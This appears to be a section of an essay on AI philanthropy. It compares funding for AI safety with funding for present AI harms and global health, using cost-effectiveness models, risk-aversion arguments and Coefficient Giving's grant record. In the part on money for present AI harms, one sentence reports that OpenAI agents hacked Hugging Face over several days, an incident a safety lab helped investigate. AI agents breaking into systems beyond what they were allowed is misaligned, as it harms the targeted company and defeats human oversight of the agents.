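Effective altruists originally used neglectedness to argue for funding AI safety. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that in 2016 the careers group rated ten causes on importance, tractability and neglectedness, and judged risks from AI over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that worldwide spending on AI safety was only about $9 million in 2017. By contrast, governments and large charities were already working on discrimination, fraud and malaria.

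Philanthropic funding for AI safety is surprisingly large, which bears on whether others still spend more on work on present harms. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) counted perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world who make AI safety grants, and estimated that they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, soon to pass $1 billion. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on LessWrong, gives best guesses for the main funders that add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with more than half of the 2026 total coming from Coefficient Giving. These sums may count some grants twice, and they exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

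The best-known comparable effort on the other side is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations commit $500 million to curb AI developers' influence* (2025) reported its launch that October. The coalition committed $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, which is an eighteenth of the 2026 figure for AI safety. It has also started slowly. According to Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund*, it announced its first grants in May 2026, and they totaled a little over $18 million.

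Neither total matches its label exactly. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* lists the coalition's priorities, which include automated credit decisions, the use of AI in schools and the protection of artists' work. Some of this work addresses present harms, and some aims to make AI useful or prepare for job losses that haven't happened yet. Foundations outside the coalition also fund work on bias and surveillance. The bulletin's AI safety total includes an expected $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme covers the effects of AI on young people as well as biosecurity and model safety. But adjustments for these mismatches would have to be very large to close a gap of 18 to 1.

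Government spending could close the funding gap between work on present and catastrophic AI harms. A labour inspector who investigates biased hiring software is working on present AI harms, and so is a detective who pursues criminals for cloning voices, but their employers rarely budget separately for AI. Governments also fund research and testing aimed at catastrophic risks. They probably spend more on present harms, since they have enforced laws against discrimination and fraud for decades. A funder who relies on this should estimate the amount and assess the quality of the work, because a regulator with no technical staff may spend a lot and still leave the best opportunities to foundations.

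Suppose a new foundation has $1 billion for AI this year and goes by the philanthropic figures, $1.8 billion for safety and $100 million for present harms. Its own money brings the total to $2.9 billion. With logarithmic returns, the result depends on how much more good AI safety does than work on present AI harms when both have the same amount of money:

- If safety does 3.2 times as much good, present harms should get $2.9 billion ÷ 4.2, or $690 million in all, so the foundation should add $590 million.
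- If safety does ten times as much good, present harms should get $264 million in all, and the foundation should add $164 million.
- If safety does 32 times as much good, present harms should get $88 million in all. They already have $100 million, so the foundation should give them nothing.

The last case assumes that safety is 3.2 times as good as bednets and bednets are ten times as good as audits. Anyone who thinks audits are nearly as good as bednets gets a very different answer. Neglectedness now gives a longtermist with a modest R some reason to fund work on present AI harms, but gives one with an R of 4,000 almost none. The usual argument uses neglectedness against funding this work, on the grounds that others already fund it enough.

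### Whether AI safety is still neglected

The growth of AI safety funding also affects the argument for longtermism. When Greaves and MacAskill described AI safety as "extremely neglected" in 2021, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with a focus on it and spent under $30 million a year. They added in a footnote that neglectedness is "crucial to the argument of this paper".

If returns are logarithmic, we can roughly estimate the level of spending at which the argument would stop working. If R is 4,000 when the field spends $30 million a year, it falls to 2,000 at $60 million and reaches 1 at 4,000 × $30 million, or $120 billion a year. Beyond that point the next dollar should go to bednets, provided bednets keep saving lives at the same price however much money they receive, as Greaves and MacAskill assume. The table repeats this calculation for other values of R.

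| R at $30 million a year | R at $1.8 billion a year | Yearly spending at which R reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10¹³ | 7 × 10¹¹ | $1.2 × 10²¹ |
| 4,000 | 67 | $120 billion |
| 400 | 6.7 | $12 billion |
| 32 | 0.5 | $960 million |
| 3.2 | 0.05 | $96 million |

On the main estimate, R would fall to 1 only if spending reached millions of times annual world income, so growth in the field makes no practical difference. If humanity never leaves Earth, R falls to 1 at $120 billion, which is very roughly a thousandth of annual world income and far below the 10% at which Greaves and MacAskill weren't sure their thesis would still hold. A funder who counts only living people has an R of 3.2 at $30 million and should have switched to bednets long ago.

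These thresholds are probably too low. Greaves and MacAskill estimated what an extra $1 billion would do, not what one more dollar would do when the field had $30 million, and returns would fall a long way as a funder spent that $1 billion. If their figure is an average over the full amount, all spent in one year, the first dollars must do much more good than the average, and every threshold rises about ninefold. An R of 4,000 then falls to 1 at $1.1 trillion, and an R of 3.2 does so at about $900 million. AI safety funding has passed $900 million too, but it hasn't reached the new threshold for an R of 32, which is $9 billion.

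The 80,000 Hours rating gives another rough check. Spending on AI safety has grown about 200-fold since 2017. If nothing else had changed, a thousandfold lead over health in the developing world would have shrunk to fivefold. Disagreement about tractability could easily reverse a lead that small.

However, there are also new things to pay for. AI systems are far more capable than in 2017, many experts expect dangerous ones sooner, and researchers can now test for failures that they could then only speculate about. Hazell, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving, has written that his team tripled both its staff and its grants within a year, and he thinks each dollar did about as much good as before. He is judging his own work, but this is some evidence that a shortage of people to find and check projects has held the field back more than a shortage of projects. *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient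 Giving's 2026 call for people to start new AI safety initiatives, refers to critical problems "that no one owns", which suggests that some problems can be neglected even when the field has plenty of money.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported Alexander Berger's projection that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has since listed. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites a range of $37 billion to $100 billion a year and asks how much of it AI safety could use well. If the whole $40 billion went to AI safety, then by the table's thresholds a funder who started with an R of 4,000 should still prefer safety to bednets by about 3 to 1, while one who started with 400 should have stopped favoring safety at $12 billion.

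The money could also disappear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that major safety donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have much of their wealth invested in AI, and asks how likely the leading labs are to lose 80% of their value within two years. After such a crash, the field might be neglected again and the next dollar for safety would do more good, unless slower AI progress also made the funding less valuable, as one person replied to Chen.

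## Portfolio reasoning

Defenders of the pledge sometimes argue that a foundation shouldn't stake everything on AI safety work, because nobody knows whether it will succeed. A financial adviser would similarly tell a donor whose whole fortune is in AI companies to diversify. But people use the word "portfolio" for several different arguments, and depending on which one it followed, a foundation might give most of its money to people alive now or give them nothing.

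### Spreading risk

Investors diversify because losing a sum of money usually hurts more than gaining the same sum helps. If a woman stakes her $100,000 savings on a coin toss, she ends up with either $200,000 or nothing. Gaining the second $100,000 would improve her life much less than losing the first would damage it. By spreading her savings over many unrelated shares, she can avoid ruin without giving up much return.

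Saving lives is different, because the 500th child a foundation saves has as much to lose as the first. Suppose a foundation with $1 million can choose between two programmes, each with an independent 50% chance of working. If they work, the first saves 520 people per $1 million and the second saves 500. Putting everything into the first saves 260 people on average. An even split saves 255 on average, but it cuts the chance of saving nobody from 50% to 25%. A *risk-neutral* funder cares only about the average, so it accepts the higher chance of saving nobody in order to save five more people on average.

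Coefficient Giving accepts, as Karnofsky did in 2016, that philanthropists can take bigger risks than investors, and it divides its money for reasons other than reducing risk. If a risk-neutral funder ranks AI safety first, the comparison with investing is no reason for it to spend anything on present harms.

### Fear of a bad outcome for the world

Some funders are risk-averse, but it matters what they are risk-averse about. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes risk aversion about how well the world goes from risk aversion about how much difference one's own gift makes.

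A funder with the first attitude gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. In a type of model championed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, the funder can do this by shrinking the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves the world with a value of 0, and a 90% chance that the world carries on with a value of 100. One grant would cut the chance of catastrophe to 9%. Another would pay for nets and raise the value of the surviving world to 101.1. Both add about one point of expected value. But if the funder squares the chance of survival before multiplying, the results differ:

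- With no grant, the world scores 0.90² × 100 = 81.
- With the nets, it scores 0.90² × 101.1 = 81.9.
- With the safety grant, it scores 0.91² × 100 = 82.8.

The safety grant now adds twice as much as the nets. This kind of caution therefore gives a funder a reason to spend less, or possibly nothing, on people alive today.

The result can change if human survival might lead to something worse than extinction. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) discusses an argument that people making choices for others should be cautious unless they know the others' attitude to risk. Some philosophers have claimed that such caution makes preventing extinction less desirable, because survival carries serious risks. A foundation that agreed might fund work to prevent a permanent AI-enabled dictatorship. Some of that work, such as campaigns against state surveillance,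 would also address present AI harms, but buying nets would do little to prevent a dictatorship.

### Fear of making no difference

Greaves and colleagues describe a donor called Evie, who has $1,000 to give. She is convinced that preventing extinction has the highest expected value, but her gift has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing it. The same gift to a health charity would very probably do a modest amount of good. Many donors in her position choose the health charity and say they are avoiding risk. They are avoiding the risk that their own gift will achieve nothing, an attitude Greaves and colleagues call *difference-making risk aversion*.

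A foundation could feel the same way. Suppose it has $100 million and scores its work by the square root of the number of lives it saves, so that saving four times as many people counts only twice as much. At $4,000 a life, nets would save 25,000 people, for a score of 158. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the same $100 million would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in a million. If preventing the catastrophe would save 10¹⁴ people, AI safety has an expected score of 10⁷ ÷ 10⁶ = 10. Nets score about 16 times as high, even though AI safety saves 4,000 times as many lives in expectation.

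The table shows how this foundation should divide its money if the future population is larger.

| People saved by preventing the catastrophe | Nets | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | $100 million | Nothing |
| 10¹⁶ | $62.5 million | $37.5 million |
| 10¹⁸ | $625,000 | $99.4 million |
| 10²⁴ | 63 cents | Everything else |

These figures assume that the foundation knows how many people will live in the future. If 10²⁴ is instead an average produced by a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10³⁶ people, that chance adds only 1 to the score for AI safety, and the whole budget again goes to nets. Difference-making risk aversion can therefore justify spending a very large share of the budget on people alive now. It gives weaker support to work on present AI harms, because an audit or a lawsuit is more likely to fail than a net programme.

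Greaves and colleagues object that people with this attitude are not acting purely from concern for others. In a version of one of their examples, a coin toss decides how many people survive, and a donor can fund either grant A or grant B.

| | Survivors if heads | Survivors if tails |
|---|---|---|
| No grant | 10 | 0 |
| Grant A | 20 | 10 |
| Grant B | 10 | 22 |

Either grant leaves a 50% chance that only ten people survive. In the better case, B leaves 22 survivors and A leaves 20, so anyone who cares only about the number of survivors should choose B. But A is certain to save ten people, while B has a 50% chance of saving nobody. A donor who used the square-root rule would choose A unless B left more than 40 survivors in the better case.

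The forum post *Better difference-making views* proposes several repairs, one of which is to rank each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. With no grant, the outcomes are 0 and 10. Grant A raises them to 10 and 20, and grant B raises them to 10 and 22, so the donor now chooses B. A foundation that adopted this repair would probably still prefer nets to AI safety, because its safety grants would improve only one outcome in a million.

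*Should we give to more than one charity?* (Snowden, 2019) rejects all risk aversion in choices that affect other people's welfare. On this view, people may be cautious with their own prospects but should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others. Suppose 1,000 people are ill. One treatment will certainly cure 500 of them, though nobody knows which 500, and another has a 52% chance of curing everyone. Each patient has a 50% chance of recovery with the first treatment and 52% with the second, so every patient has a reason to want the second, even though a cautious donor might choose the first.

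Greaves and colleagues stop short of calling difference-making preferences wrong. A foundation could sincerely promise money to people alive now because it wants to be sure of achieving something, but it would have to admit that it cared partly about its own record.

### Rethink Priorities' models

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on global health, animal welfare and AI, has built models to show how much attitudes to risk affect a donor's choices. Its paper *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* is part of a 2023 series that examined whether maximising expected value puts existential risk ahead of everything else.

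Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the CRAFT Sequence* describes a later series that produced two tools for donors. The portfolio builder recommends a split between causes based on the donor's assumptions about how quickly returns fall in each cause and how to treat risk. The other simulates a moral parliament, in which Rethink Priorities represents each worldview as a combination of moral theories, values and attitudes to risk.

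In the portfolio builder, maximising expected value tended to favour work on existential risk, but not under every plausible assumption. Even slight risk aversion usually moved money towards global health and animal welfare, because the risk-averse settings penalise work that may achieve nothing or do harm. Rethink Priorities warns that the recommendations are only as good as their inputs, which are very uncertain, and that the tools assume a donor acts alone.

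The newest model decides how real money is spent. On 20 May, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among eight other funds. Two of them work on global health, three on animals and three on catastrophic risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The model works in three stages:

1. It simulates each fund's results thousands or millions of times and measures them in units that suit the fund, such as years of human life or years of chicken suffering averted.
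2. Each of 14 worldviews turns those results into a single score. A worldview sets how much animals matter, how much to count effects in each of six periods, and how heavily to penalise long shots and possible harm.
3. Several methods of combining worldviews, including Nash bargaining and expected choiceworthiness, each propose a division of an assumed $200 million. The model averages the proposals. It hands out the money $2 million at a time and lowers its estimate of each fund's value as the fund fills up.

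Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now lists six ways of combining the worldviews, down from as many as nine at the launch.

Rethink Priorities confirmed, in reply to questions about the fund, that a worldview with any meaningful concern for effects more than 500 years away tends to give the catastrophe funds enormous scores. These scores don't decide the whole budget, partly because five of the 14 worldviews, with a combined credence of 30%, ignore everything more than a century away. A very risk-averse worldview may also reject some of the catastrophe funds, even if it gives the distant future a weight of only 1%, because those funds have some chance of making extinction more likely.

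One reader doubted that 46% of the money should go to animal welfare when AI was advancing so fast. Rethink Priorities answered that the model already cuts the value of work outside AI by 40% to account for this. Raising the cut to 90% would not move much more money to AI, because some worldviews are too risk-averse to favor work that is unlikely to succeed, even when the alternatives are worth much less. The 40% figure is little more than an educated guess, based on informal conversations with several people.

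The model supports giving a large share to people and animals alive now, partly because Rethink Priorities gave substantial credence to worldviews that favour them. It is better evidence of what follows from its assumptions than of whether they are right. The sums are also still small, with a little more than $700,000 distributed in the first round, according to Rethink Priorities' update *Cross-Cause Fund*.

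None of the eight funds specialises in present AI harms. The model measures health, income, animal suffering and years of life saved, so being unfairly rejected for a job counts only if it makes someone poorer or ill. Rethink Priorities is considering adding non-partisan work to protect democracy, some of which might address surveillance.

### Keeping options open and learning

A risk-neutral funder may still want to keep a small programme running in case it changes its mind. Coefficient Giving says its views have changed significantly over the past decade, and that working on several causes lets it move money quickly when they change again. Economists call this benefit *option value*.

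The option value of a programme on present AI harms may justify only a small budget. Suppose a foundation with $1 billion thinks there is a 20% chance that it will later decide to spend $100 million on work on present AI harms. If it had no experienced staff by then, it would waste half the money. Having a team ready would therefore give it a 20% chance of saving $50 million, which is worth up to $10 million, or 1% of its budget.

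A funder can also make grants to learn. Tomasik recommends trying many new charities to see which work best, including some that look less promising at first. This helps only if the donor finds out the results and can act on them. Work on present AI harms meets these conditions fairly well. A foundation can learn within a year or two whether an audit made an employer fix its software, but it may never know whether a grant helped prevent a catastrophe. What it learns about testing AI systems or getting companies to comply might also help with catastrophic risks.

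A funder would learn much less about AI from funding nets, so the value of learning is one of the few arguments that favour an audit over nets. Coefficient Giving says that its global health work similarly informs its biosecurity work, although it can't always predict which lessons will carry over. But a funder that only wants to learn needs enough grants to learn from, which might cost a few million dollars, and has no reason to continue once it has learned what it wanted to know.

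Coefficient Giving also thinks that funding a range of causes attracts staff with different perspectives and helps outsiders see that it cares about helping others in general. Karnofsky pointed out that a funder that backs only long shots may go for years without a success, and can't easily tell whether the reason is poor judgment or bad luck. Funding bed nets or legal aid would give it some results to check.

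Critics can reply that a funder with these motives is using present victims as a means. Émile Torres makes a similar complaint about longtermists who help people now for the sake of the far future. The motive would affect which grants the funder made. If it paid for audits to learn from them, it would choose the most informative cases, even if other victims had suffered more. If it wanted a good reputation, it would choose cases that newspapers were likely to report, and it might stop funding this work once reporters lost interest.

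The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the funder's promise is false, because a foundation can sincerely intend to pay for audits that are useful to it. The foundation would be dishonest, though, if it told the public that it funded audits because discrimination mattered as much as extinction, when its trustees had approved the money to improve its image.

### Donors who divide the work

Snowden argues that the most persuasive reasons for giving to several charities apply to large grantmaking institutions rather than to typical individual donors. This fits most of the arguments above. A teacher who gives $500 a year has no staff to train and is unlikely to learn much from her gift.

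The teacher may still belong to a community of donors who together support many causes. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity?* describes what happens if everyone gives to the best charity that still needs money. Donors fund one charity until it can't use any more, then move on to the next, so several charities get funded even though nobody splits a gift.

A community can also take risks that would worry a single donor. Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors, Rio and Renzo, who can each fund a safe project or a risky one. A safe project saves two people but does a little harm, while a risky one saves either four people or nobody. If both donors choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed. If each wants to be sure of making a difference, both choose safe projects, and together they save four people but do some harm. By both taking the risk, they would save the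 same number without the harm, although one of them would have achieved nothing.

AI safety donors can't rely on this kind of averaging in the same way. If 1,000 donors fund 1,000 unrelated medical trials, some will probably succeed, but if they all try to prevent the same AI catastrophe, their money either prevents it or doesn't. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, even $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference. A community that wanted to be confident of achieving something would therefore need to spend part of its money elsewhere.

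How much a community should spend on people alive now depends on what its members value and how quickly returns fall as spending rises, and coordination doesn't determine either. Like the money other donors already give, coordination helps justify a pledge that society will fund both kinds of work, but not a pledge that a single funder will.

Specialising also depends on other donors funding the work a foundation leaves out. Rethink Priorities notes that one funder's grants may attract other funders or lead them to withdraw, and that there is little data on which will happen. A foundation that leaves work on present AI harms to the Humanity AI coalition should check that the coalition, which has started slowly, is spending enough.

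## What funders have done with their money

Critics who say that longtermist funders must treat people alive now as negligible are in effect predicting that those funders will spend almost nothing on present people. For instance, with logarithmic returns and an R of 4,000, bednets would get about $250,000 of a $1 billion budget.

Coefficient Giving is the best funder to test this on because it is the largest funder of AI safety and publishes figures for both kinds of work.

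### Coefficient Giving's totals by cause

| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity | GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | About $100 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | About $100 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million for part of the year | $1 billion committed |
| 2027–28 | No figure yet | No figure yet | $3.5 billion committed |

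The AI and biosecurity figures come from Coefficient Giving's update on that work, where "AI safety" means technical research, security and training people for the field. The GiveWell figures for 2024 and 2025 are yearly averages from a three-year, $300 million commitment, which Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) dates to October 2023. The table leaves out Coefficient Giving's funding for farm animal welfare, scientific research and other global health work.

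According to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024. By those figures, AI safety's share of its giving rose from roughly a quarter in 2024 to roughly a third in 2025. From those two years alone, a critic could reasonably have expected the share going to present causes to keep falling.

In December 2025 Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, which it expected to be a little over 10% of its giving that year. Karnofsky had proposed the same share for "straightforward charity" in 2018. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised the figure to $1 billion, which would be a tenth of its 2026 giving only if it gave away $10 billion. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) called the increase "a one-off surge rather than a new steady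 state". But in November Reid announced $1.5 billion more for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028, so the surge will last at least three years.

Coefficient Giving's largest grant to date was also for people alive now. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced $212 million for the Against Malaria Foundation's bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and GiveWell added $64 million. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation in which Geoffrey Irving will lead alignment research.

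A funder with an astronomical benefit ratio probably would not spend this way. In the logarithmic model, a funder acting alone gives $1 billion to each cause only if R is 1, meaning that AI safety and bednets do equally good work at equal funding. A high R is even less likely to explain the split once other donors are counted, because they give far more to global health than to AI safety.

However, by 30 November, Coefficient Giving had granted only about $373.4 million of the $1 billion in 2026, through 30 grants that GiveWell recommended. GiveWell may be unable to use the rest this year. It made $418 million of grants in 2025 from all its donors, and GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) expected the 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion. Still, $373.4 million is about 1,500 times what the model would allow a funder with an R of 4,000.

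### The stated reasons

Coefficient Giving's main explanation is that it expects much more money for global health soon, from Good Ventures and from other donors. If so, it makes sense to spend more now, because saving a life will cost more once those donors have funded the best programmes. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand into new regions before they can use larger sums. Reid adds that the push to spend more comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Good Ventures, who have long wanted to give their money away faster.

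To spend this much, Coefficient Giving had to accept less good per dollar. In December 2025 its limit for health grants was about $50 per year of healthy life saved, and in July 2026 it raised the limit to $100. A funder losing interest in present people would instead demand more from each health grant, leaving more money for AI.

In 2023, Coefficient Giving made its standard for global health grants stricter, which it attributes to falling assets, better opportunities and "shifting allocations in our portfolio". It doesn't say how much each factor mattered, but the shifting allocations are at least consistent with what critics fear.

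Philosophy played a small part in the decision to give GiveWell more money. Alexander Berger thought GiveWell's safe, well-tested grants had some extra value because they balanced Coefficient Giving's riskier health grants, and he described this as a modest form of worldview diversification. Reid, who worked on the decision with him, agreed on the funding but thought the cost-effectiveness estimates already captured those benefits.

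A critic could also offer a practical explanation. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grantmaking says that staff time, not money, is the main limit on the team's work. GiveWell finds and checks its own grants, so Coefficient Giving can send it hundreds of millions of dollars with little extra work. Money for nets may therefore have taken very little away from the AI programme in 2026.

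This explains why the money didn't go to AI safety this year, but not why it went to nets. A funder with an R in the trillions would keep the $4.5 billion until it had hired enough people to spend it on preventing catastrophe. It would value even a small chance of using the money well later more than saving all the children the nets will save.

### AI shares for malaria nets

Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. In October 2026 the Against Malaria Foundation announced that it would receive any shares that Coefficient Giving obtains from these investments. If one of the companies becomes valuable, the foundation will use the profit to buy bednets.

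Coefficient Giving also funds work on AI policy, and people would have grounds to distrust that work if the funder stood to profit from AI companies. The shares were given away at once to remove this conflict of interest, not because nets do more good than AI safety. Moskovitz and Tuna similarly moved their own early investment in Anthropic to an undisclosed nonprofit last year, according to the Associated Press.

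The gift is weak evidence of concern for people with malaria, since a funder could make it only to protect its reputation in Washington. It is slightly better evidence that Coefficient Giving does not plan to spend everything on longtermist causes. It could have looked for a recipient that worked on pandemics or nuclear war and had no part in AI policy, as a convinced longtermist would have done. Nobody knows what the shares will be worth, and the foundation has warned its donors not to expect cash from them for some time.

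### Money for present AI harms

Coefficient Giving has made grants for malaria, but these aren't evidence that it funds work on discrimination, surveillance or fraud by AI systems. There is much less evidence of grants for that work.

The closest example is Coefficient Giving's 2026 *Request for Proposals* on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI. It offers $10 million to $30 million in total for research, policy work and new organisations that deal with AI futures which are "not catastrophic or human extinction-level but still discontinuous". Coefficient Giving is most interested in poorer countries, which it expects to bear more of the harm and get fewer of the benefits.

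Most of the suggested projects prepare for things that haven't happened yet. One would study how a government could raise taxes if AI lowers wages. Another would help countries find new ways to grow their economies if automation eliminates their call centres and software outsourcing. Several concern medicine, for example by preparing drug regulators and clinical trials for a large increase in AI-designed treatments.

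Two suggestions come close to addressing present AI harms. Coefficient Giving would consider paying to strengthen regulators in poorer countries so that they can oversee automated hiring, gig-work platforms and AI-driven financial services. It would also consider funding a quarterly survey of incomes, hours and jobs in the industries most exposed to AI, including content moderation, where low-paid workers screen disturbing material. Both are only examples, and Coefficient Giving says it isn't committed to funding anyone who proposes them.

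The call doesn't mention discrimination, surveillance or fraud. It excludes projects that only use AI as a tool to improve health or schooling, which Coefficient Giving funds elsewhere, and it leaves catastrophic risks to a separate fund. Applicants have to show an effect on health or economic prosperity. Applicants who wanted to stop hiring software from rejecting women would therefore have to justify the project by the wages women lose, and the insult of being rejected for their sex wouldn't count.

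Even if the whole $30 million went to present AI harms, it would be about 3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety this year.

Coefficient Giving's AI safety money does support some work on AI harms that have already occurred. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory that Coefficient Giving funds, helped to investigate, and Stan reports that OpenAI brought Redwood in. But Redwood studies such incidents because they may foreshadow worse ones, so it would have had no comparable reason to investigate a landlord's tenant-screening software.

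### Funders that concentrate

Some funders have behaved much more as the critics predict. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, chiefly by making AI safer and preventing engineered pandemics, and it committed more than $100 million within a few months. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, and William MacAskill, who advised it, are two of the philosophers behind the longtermist argument.

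FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned, and Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. Charities that had counted on further grants had to look for other funding. Any pledge that depends on one volatile fortune carries this risk, whatever cause it is meant for.

80,000 Hours made a similar turn. It gives career advice rather than grants, but it also has a limited budget to divide. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but still produced advice on other causes. In 2025 it announced that its new work would focus on helping people make the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI means AI with roughly human abilities in every area. 80,000 Hours kept its older material online.

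80,000 Hours said it made this decision because it thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and that few people were working on the risks. Its argument didn't rely on trillions of future lives, and someone who cared only about people alive today could have made the same decision if they shared its forecast. So although the decision concentrated resources on AGI, it is a poor example of the expected-value arithmetic that critics have in mind.

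Other funds specialise from the start. The Long-Term Future Fund supports work on AI, pandemics and similar threats, and a donor who wants to buy bednets gives to a different fund. Some of the Long-Term Future Fund's donors may give just as much to malaria charities, so its grants don't show whether a donor gives only to work on such threats. Finding that out would require a record of the donor's whole giving, which is usually private.

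These organisations also said openly what they were doing. The Future Fund had its purpose in its name, and 80,000 Hours published its change of direction. Neither promised to pay for work on both kinds of harm and then paid for only one.

### Plans at OpenAI and Anthropic

The largest sums are still to come. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and owns 26% of it. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, valued that stake at about $130 billion in October. The foundation has committed $25 billion over the longer term to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its name for protecting society against AI's risks.

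In March 2026 OpenAI said its foundation would spend at least $1 billion over the following year on life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. Some of this spending addresses present AI harms. Fortune (2026) reported that the foundation would try to reduce AI's effects on employment and on mental health, especially children's.

The grants it has announced since then are mostly for other purposes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million for scientific datasets that could help researchers develop treatments. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 American nonprofits that will share $50 million, or about $300,000 each, to explore how AI could help with housing advice, the arts or local news. The recipients may decide not to use AI, but the programme is meant to help communities benefit from it, not to compensate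 or defend people it has harmed.

The OpenAI Foundation says on its website that it is "built to address both" the benefits of AI and the challenges it brings. Present and catastrophic harms both fall under "challenges", so the phrase doesn't commit the foundation to any particular division between them.

Its spending on children's mental health is also hard to interpret. OpenAI makes a chatbot that many young people use, and its owner has a commercial interest in being seen to deal with the consequences. The money could do a lot of good whatever the motive, but it is weak evidence of how people who fear extinction treat other problems.

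The shares that Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away were worth $112 billion at the company's November listing price. If the founders spent 1% of that on present AI harms, it would come to $1.12 billion, more than twice what the ten foundations in Humanity AI have committed over five years. The Associated Press reports that the donors' priorities are still unclear and that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring.

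The few clues about how Anthropic's founders and staff will give are mixed. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog in 2010 about his own donation, which suggests he was interested in global health well before he ran an AI company. The US Treasury secretary has said that at least one co-founder will give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children that few effective altruists would rank highly. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation-matching scheme, and early employees could have each dollar they gave matched with three more.

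Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new charitable fund, if stockholders approve. At the listing price, those shares would be worth about $75 billion. The only use it discusses at length is helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, for which Anthropic has already committed $200 million, nearly seven times the upper limit of Coefficient Giving's call for proposals. Anthropic will continue to pay for safety research from its ordinary budget. If the plan goes ahead, a company whose founders worry about catastrophe may therefore have a charitable fund that spends much of its money on addressing economic harm to people alive now.

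### Whether fear of extinction took money from other work

Critics predict that talk of extinction draws non-longtermist funding away from groups that work on current harms, even those that have never depended on longtermist donors.

At the end of 2023, an AI governance worker who leaned towards the safety side complained that people were asserting or denying this without evidence, and looked for some. Public attention to extinction risk had jumped that spring, so one test was whether two large American foundations, Ford and MacArthur, had since given less to three organisations that study or campaign against current harms. The table shows the directly comparable grants as yearly amounts.

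| Funder and recipient | Grant made in 2021 | Grant made in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 a year | $443,000 a year |
| Ford to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $333,000 a year | $550,000 a year |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $100,000 a year | $175,000 a year |

All three increased. Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms.

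Funding was one of five kinds of evidence, and most of the others supported the same conclusion. Campaigners against current harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In a simple statistical model of Google searches, greater interest in extinction risk was associated with slightly more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and slightly less in copyright, with no clear effect on most other topics. On the other side, three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit were on subjects related to existential risk.

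This evidence is thin, as the person who collected it admitted. It covers only three recipients, and the MacArthur grants have no exact date. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of the 2023 decisions may reflect what trustees thought before the spring. The biggest difficulty is that ChatGPT had made AI of every kind a more popular subject, which could have raised grants even if they were still smaller than they would have been had nobody mentioned extinction.

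Later figures support the same conclusion and have the same weakness. Humanity AI's $500 million was announced in October 2025, after two more years of warnings about catastrophe and no sign of a collapse in funding. So the strong claim that these warnings would deprive other work of money looks false. The milder claim that such work would have grown faster without them may be true, but a list of grants can't settle it.

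The Ford and MacArthur grants are evidence for the society pledge, because they show that American philanthropy as a whole has increased its spending on both kinds of harm. But neither foundation is longtermist, so their grants don't show whether a funder who counts future lives would ever pay for an audit.

### What a grant list can prove about sincerity

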